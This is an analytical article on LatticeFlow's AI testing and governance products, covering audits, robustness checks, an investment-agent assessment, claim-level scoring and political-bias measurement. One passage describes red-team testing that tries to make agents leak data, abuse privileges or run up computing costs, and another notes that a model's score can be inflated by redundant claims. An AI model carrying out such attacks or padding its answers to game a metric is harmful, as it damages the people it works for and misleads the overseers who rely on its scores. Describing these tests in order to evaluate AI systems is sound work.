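In April 2023 LatticeFlow began offering formal assessments with DEKRA, a German company that tests and inspects products from cars to industrial equipment. LatticeFlow (2023) said the service followed "the latest ISO standards for data quality and model robustness" but did not name the standards.

One likely candidate is ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021, an overview of how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI*, a Luxembourg government data sheet from July 2023, lists it among five main published ISO standards on trustworthy AI. None of the other four is specifically about data quality. LatticeFlow and DEKRA were both involved in writing new standards, so they may have worked from drafts. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 is a technical report (TR), which offers information and does not set requirements, so a company that follows its advice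 still has to decide what score is good enough.

The first named client was Migros Bank, a Swiss bank that finances car leases arranged through the online provider Gowago. Gowago's model predicts what a car will be worth when the lease ends. If it predicts 20,000 francs and the car sells for 16,000, the lease payments were probably too low to cover the car's loss in value. According to the announcement republished by Silicon Canals, DEKRA audited how Gowago developed, tested and operated the system, while LatticeFlow tested data quality, robustness and deployment. A robustness test might check that a few extra kilometers do not change the prediction by thousands of francs. The companies have not published the actual tests.

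DEKRA says the bank commissioned the work for reasons including internal risk management and the Swiss financial regulator's demand for a complete audit trail. It calls the technical evaluation independent because LatticeFlow had no part in designing or building the model. The announcement reports the "successful completion" of the assessment, but not whether the model did well. It includes no scores, faults or pass mark, and does not mention a certificate.

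An assessment produces findings, and the client can decide what to do about them. Certification adds a formal decision by a certification body that a product or process meets specified requirements. LatticeFlow blurs the two in its launch announcement, which describes the platform as one for "evaluating and certifying" data and models. The word is more confusing still because in the founders' research field, to "certify" a neural network is to prove a mathematical property such as local robustness, without a certification body.

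Under a December 2023 partnership, LatticeFlow agreed to supply technical tests to CertifAI, a joint venture of PwC and DEKRA that was building a platform for certifying AI systems. The results would serve as evidence for certification decisions that LatticeFlow itself would not make. They describe the version tested and may no longer hold once the developer retrains the model.

### The same tests on every version

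LatticeFlow (2024) released Suite 2.0 that November, with repeated testing as a main feature. Its Health Checks let a company choose a set of tests and rerun them whenever the data or the model changes. Some tests look for duplicate images, wrong labels or leakage, and users can add their own rules, such as a ban on rotated images. Other tests look for blind spots, using recorded properties, such as brightness, or the platform's concepts, such as "images with people wearing glasses".

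The example suits Jumio, an American company that verifies people's identities online and announced a partnership with LatticeFlow the same month. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Jumio tests a face-matching model on 10,000 pairs of photographs, and that 2,000 of them show someone wearing glasses:

- The old version is right on 97% of the pairs without glasses and 95% of those with glasses, or 96.6% overall.
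- The new version is right on 99% and 90%, or 97.2% overall.

A team that looked only at the overall score would release the new version, even though it makes twice as many mistakes on people with glasses. A Health Check could flag the decline before release, but the team would still need to know whether the model was rejecting more genuine customers, which inconveniences them, or accepting more impostors, which allows fraud. A looser matching threshold could reduce wrongful rejections but let more impostors through.

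The check could also miss worse performance on people with rimless glasses if the concept detects only thick frames. If engineers keep adjusting a model to pass the same test, its score may improve more than its performance on new customers, so they need new images from time to time.

LatticeFlow used glasses as an example, and neither company has reported that Jumio's models had trouble with them. Jumio wrote in its own announcement that it would use the platform to find failures, strengthen fraud protection and prepare for the EU's AI Act. LatticeFlow later wrote in a customer story that the partnership had led to "measurable improvements" in fraud protection and fairness, but it gave no measurements.

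## Assessing generative AI and agents, 2024–2026

A tester can check whether a model has correctly identified a crack in a photograph of a rail by comparing its answer with a label. This does not work for language models, which answer in whole sentences. If a banker asks which of two companies has the higher return on equity (yearly profit as a share of the owners' capital), dozens of differently worded answers would be acceptable, and a bad one may contain only a single wrong figure. A program that accepted only exact matches with a stored answer would reject most of the good ones.

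Agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools or data sources, can go wrong in more places. An agent may open an outdated fact sheet, misread a table or call the wrong tool. Its answers may change when someone replaces a document, even though the model stays the same. If it has permission to send emails, a tester also has to check whether it sends any it should not.

The company's first large project in this field was COMPL-AI, a test framework that it developed with ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and launched in 2024. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but it does not specify how to test a language model for these qualities. COMPL-AI provides tests for such requirements. LatticeFlow AI's *Control AI Risk in the Agentic World* calls it the first technical approach to assessing general-purpose models against the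 Act. The company later ran COMPL-AI on models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek and announced "critical compliance gaps" in a headline. A low score does not establish a violation of the law, which is for regulators and courts to decide. A model's scores also do not carry over to an agent built on it, because the agent may have different instructions, documents and tools.

### From fault-finding to "evidence"

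The company had shifted its pitch from engineers to the people who must approve an AI system or answer for it. In September 2025 LatticeFlow AI (2025) opened early access to AI GO!, a platform for "AI Governance Operations", and promoted it with the phrase "evidence-based technical assessments". The company uses "evidence-based governance" to mean overseeing AI through repeated test results, not policies and checklists alone. LatticeFlow AI's *The AI Governance Platform to Control AI Risk* calls the opposite "AI governance theatre". On its home page, the company complains of governance "stuck in PowerPoints, checklists, and PDFs".

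When LatticeFlow AI launched its registry of governance frameworks, Tsankov, the chief executive, argued that the frameworks define requirements "but provide no guidance on how to evaluate them". A bank's policy can require a reliable chatbot, for example, and a committee can mark the requirement as met without anyone having tested the chatbot. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, argued in a statement published by LatticeFlow AI (2026) that nobody can build a "flawless, permanent wall" around AI systems, so organizations have to measure and constrain them while they run.

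Both arguments support testing, but neither shows that a particular test measures what a framework's writers intended. An organization also still needs some of the paperwork, such as a policy on who may switch an agent off if a test fails.

### Five parts of one platform

In July 2026 the company announced a single platform for finding, testing and governing AI systems. Its product pages divide the platform into five parts:

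| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Laws, standards and other frameworks | Lists of risks and controls, with tests ready to run |
| Discover | Access to a company's cloud and its own servers | An updated inventory of AI systems, data sources and connected components |
| Evaluate | An AI application or agent, test data and a choice of metrics | Scores that the user can trace to individual test cases |
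| Secure | A system to attack and the kinds of attack to try | Security gaps and suggested fixes |
| Govern | Test results and facts about how the customer uses the system | Severity scores, the status of each control and a list of open actions |

Atlas is the public registry that Tsankov was describing. According to LatticeFlow AI's *A Continuously Updated Public AI Framework Registry*, it covers more than 40 frameworks, although another company page still has "20+". One of its test packages checks for bias in screening job candidates, and another checks whether a system's answers are faithful to the documents it retrieved. The tests depend on the system's use, so a chatbot for financial advice gets different tests from a medical one. Secure tries, for example, to make an agent leak data, abuse its privileges or run up a huge computing bill, an attack known as "denial of wallet".

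LatticeFlow AI promises that every evaluation is "deterministic, reproducible, and executable". Users describe each evaluation in a readable text file, which makes the test easy to repeat, but the agent under test may answer differently the next time. The platform can also cache earlier answers, and a rerun on cached answers would produce the same score. This helps an auditor retrace a result, but testing whether the agent is stable requires new answers. Similarly, a fixed severity formula gives the same score for the same inputs, but it may not weight each risk correctly. The company's home page lists factors in the formula, such as impact and industry, but not their weights.

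The platform includes an agent, lf-agent, which can choose and run tests, interpret the results and write the report. This saves work, but customers who rely on it need someone to check its choice of tests, because a badly chosen set can miss an important fault. For customers who want more help, LatticeFlow AI introduced the AI Risk Center in September 2026, a managed service that combines the software with work by the company's experts.

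As of late 2026, LatticeFlow AI's home page and site menu no longer list a product for testing images or audio. The newsroom still lists Suite 2.0 and the audio study, and none of its headlines announces a withdrawal, so existing customers may still have the older software.

### Testing an investment agent

The most detailed public example of the new work is a February 2026 assessment of the Investment Insights Agent from Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells AI software to banks. A bank's client adviser can ask the agent in ordinary language for stocks that match a client's interests, such as those with a good sustainability rating. The agent finds the stocks, loads their fact sheets into a language model to extract reasons for investing, and drafts an email to the client. Unique AI's users include more than 40 institutions, among them the banks Pictet and Julius Baer.

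LatticeFlow AI assessed the agent against guidance on AI from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. FINMA expects banks to test AI applications before and during use, with clear performance indicators and thresholds, and to make sure people can understand and question the results. But FINMA does not prescribe technical tests, as LatticeFlow AI's *Turning AI Governance Principles into Evidence for Agentic AI in Banking* points out, so these had to be chosen for the assessment.

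LatticeFlow AI's *Investment Insights Agent AI Assessment* (2026) describes the procedure. Unique AI set up a new organization on a live system and gave the testers ordinary user accounts. The testers used only publicly documented interfaces, so any bank with the product should be able to repeat their work. They connected to the agent at three levels:

- Level 1 was the chat, as a bank employee would use it. The testers could check each statement in an answer against a known correct answer.
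- Level 2 added the passages that the agent cited, so that they could check whether those passages supported the answer.
- Level 3 added the knowledge base, the collection of documents from which the agent draws, so that software could generate test questions from it.

In one example, the user asks which funds hold stock in Oklo. The agent names a uranium and nuclear energy fund and says Oklo makes up 6.35% of the fund's net assets. A tester with chat access alone can check the percentage if they know the right figure. With the cited passage, the tester can see whether the agent took the figure from the fund's fact sheet. With the knowledge base, the tester could look for other funds with Oklo stock that the agent had missed.

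The test questions covered seven types of task:

1. finding a fact in running text, such as a record of an earnings call
2. finding a fact in structured data, such as a complicated table
3. finding several facts at once
4. calculating something from the facts found
5. finding the right fact among several similar sources
6. finding a fact for a particular year or period
7. combining information from several documents

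An agent can be scored separately on each of these types, much as a model can be scored on slices of an image dataset. Separate scores would expose an agent that reads text well but confuses 2023 with 2024. But all seven types are about retrieving facts and working with them. None tests whether a stock suits the client or whether the drafted email leaves out an important risk. An unsuitable stock or an omitted risk could cost the client money.

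### Two claims out of three

To score free text, LatticeFlow AI splits it into claims, single statements that are either true or false. It then checks whether a second text states each claim or contains enough information to imply it. The assessment includes a correct answer that yields three claims: Microsoft's return on equity is 38.8%, ABB's is 28.6%, and Microsoft's is higher. Suppose the agent gives 38.8% for Microsoft but 26.8% for ABB, an invented error in which two digits have changed places. The result depends on which text supplies the claims and which text they have to match:

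- Take the three true claims and look for them in the agent's answer. The Microsoft figure is there and the ABB figure is not. The answer also supports the comparison without stating it, because 38.8 is more than 26.8. The score is two out of three, or 67%, and measures how much of the truth the answer contains.
- Take the agent's claims and compare them with the correct answer. The agent gave two figures and one is right, so the score is 50%. This measures how much of the answer is true.
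- Take the agent's claims and compare them with the passages it cited. If the fact sheet has 28.6%, the agent misread it and again scores 50%. If the fact sheet itself has 26.8%, perhaps because it covers a different year, the agent scores 100% and is still wrong.

An engineer needs the comparison with the passages to know what to repair. If the model misread a table, the system needs a better model or better table extraction. If the sheet came from the wrong year, the fault is probably in the search or the document collection.

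The percentages give every claim the same weight, although how much an error matters depends on how the answer is used. The agent's answer was good enough for an adviser who only wanted to know which company had the higher return, but an adviser who copied the ABB figure into an email would give the client a wrong number. An agent can also score higher by adding redundant claims. If this one had added that Microsoft's return was higher, two of its three claims would have been right, raising the share of correct claims from 50% to 67% without fixing the mistake.

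The checking itself is another source of error. All the tests were automated, so software had to split the answers into claims and judge them. It probably used another language model, since the company advertises "LLM judges" as part of the platform. The assessment does not identify the judge or give its error rate. That rate matters most when agents make few errors. If an agent is wrong on 2% of claims and the judge on 5%, many of the reported errors will be the judge's.

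### What "comply" means

LatticeFlow AI gave the agent the status "comply" on all four risks it considered: inadequate testing, insufficient monitoring, lack of explainability and lack of reproducibility. According to a footnote, this status means that the system's capabilities, performance, documentation and architecture enable a bank to comply with FINMA's guidance. It does not mean that a bank using the agent already complies.

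It is fairly easy to establish whether an agent has a given capability. For example, FINMA wants banks to track how often users override an AI system, so an assessment can check whether the agent's software can log overrides. Such a log makes monitoring possible, but it does not show whether advisers override the answers they should.

"Comply" is much harder to interpret for performance. The assessment sets no pass thresholds and contains no scores, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent got 70% or 99% of claims right, or what result would have changed the verdict. According to another footnote, a technical assessment includes defining a suitable set of tests that can run automatically. On the weakest reading, then, "comply" means that a bank could test the agent properly, not that the agent did well.

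LatticeFlow AI says it left the thresholds to each bank because they depend on how much risk the bank accepts and what other safeguards it has. That is sensible, because a bank whose advisers verify every figure can tolerate more errors than one whose advisers send the drafts unread. The company also warns that performance depends on the data, so every bank has to repeat the tests with its own documents. These are good reasons not to set one pass mark for every bank, but they do not explain the missing scores. A bank choosing a threshold would want to know how the agent scored in the original test.

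The company also says that its assessment is not a certification and does not guarantee that a certification body would grant one. The assessment covered one version of Unique AI's platform. It left out duties that a bank would still have even if it accepted all four verdicts, such as keeping an inventory of its AI systems and assigning responsibilities.

The assessment was only partly independent. The document calls it an "independent, third-party" assessment, and LatticeFlow AI did not build the agent. But LatticeFlow AI's *First FINMA-Aligned Technical Blueprint Sets a New Standard to Govern Agentic AI* (2026) announces a "joint initiative" of the two firms, and Unique AI writes that it developed the blueprint "together with" LatticeFlow AI. The vendor therefore helped develop the method used to judge its own product. LatticeFlow AI also presents Unique AI as a customer. These ties do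 not make the verdicts wrong, but they make the missing scores more of a problem, since outsiders have no numbers to check. Neither firm reports that FINMA reviewed or approved the work.

The announcement also overstates the result by presenting the blueprint as evidence for uses such as checking new clients' identities and detecting money laundering. The published assessment covers only the investment agent. A bank could reuse the approach elsewhere, but would need a different set of questions and correct answers. Four verdicts without figures are also an awkward example for a company that campaigns against checklists.

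### Partners and a mention by Gartner

In January 2026 LatticeFlow AI bought AI Sonar, a product that finds the AI systems a large company has. According to IT Brand Pulse's *The Industry’s First End-to-End, Evidence-Based AI Governance Platform*, a promotional article, AI Sonar searches cloud and local infrastructure and links each system to the business service that uses it. It can also find "shadow AI", which employees use without approval. The systems it finds then go to AI GO! for testing. Discover now does AI Sonar's job in the combined platform.

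Two much larger companies help bring the product to customers. KPMG Switzerland became a partner for risk assessments in 2024. The German software company SAP also became a partner in March 2026, and the platform became available in SAP's online store, according to TechIntelPro's *LatticeFlow AI Partners with SAP to Enable Enterprise AI Risk Control* (2026). By June, LatticeFlow AI listed both among the organizations that trust it. The partnerships suggest that both firms see a market for such tests, but they are weaker evidence than a purchase by an unconnected company would be, because a partner may gain from the product's sales.

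LatticeFlow AI's June announcement was about the first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms from Gartner, a research firm whose reports many companies consult before buying software. A Magic Quadrant charts vendors as leaders, challengers, visionaries or niche players. LatticeFlow AI's headline was that Gartner had "recognized" it, but the company's download page uses the more modest "mentioned in".

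The difference may matter, because Gartner can discuss a vendor in such a report without placing it on the chart. In its July announcement, LatticeFlow AI claimed that Gartner recognized it as "the pioneering vendor" in the shift to evidence-based governance, but did not name a field. The company would surely have mentioned it if Gartner had put it among the leaders. The safest reading is that Gartner's analysts included LatticeFlow AI in their account of the market. Gartner attaches a notice that it does not endorse the vendors in its publications.

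### Measuring political bias

On September 16, 2026, LatticeFlow AI announced what it called the first independent framework for measuring political bias in AI models. It reported that bias was growing as more organizations adopted Chinese models, but the announcement's headline and summary include no figures. To show growth, the company would have to ask older and newer models the same questions and score the answers the same way. Otherwise, the average could rise only because the newer sample contained more Chinese models.

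"First" is hard to defend without a narrow definition. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (March 2026), Lim and Röttger had already compared American and Chinese models on political issues concerning both countries. They asked their questions in English and Chinese to find out how far bias depends on the language of the question as well as on the model's origin.

A later test by Vals AI, another company that evaluates models, shows how many choices such a measurement involves. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes hundreds of sensitive questions about China, some factual and some about opinions or values. The team varied the language, what the model knew about the user, and whether it worked as an agent, then scored each model's lean on a scale from −1 to +1. An answer counted as leaning toward China if, among other things, it agreed with official positions. That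 rule could penalize a model for agreeing with a correct official position, so the score depends partly on the choice of questions.

Ozerov found that the common picture of Chinese models as firmly loyal to the government was too simple. GLM-5.3 Flash, for instance, answered with a plain yes when asked whether China violates human rights. LatticeFlow AI soon reported another exception, announcing in an October headline that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, "breaks the Chinese AI bias pattern", though with "a catch". A customer choosing a model would therefore do better to test it in the languages its users speak than to rely on its country of origin.
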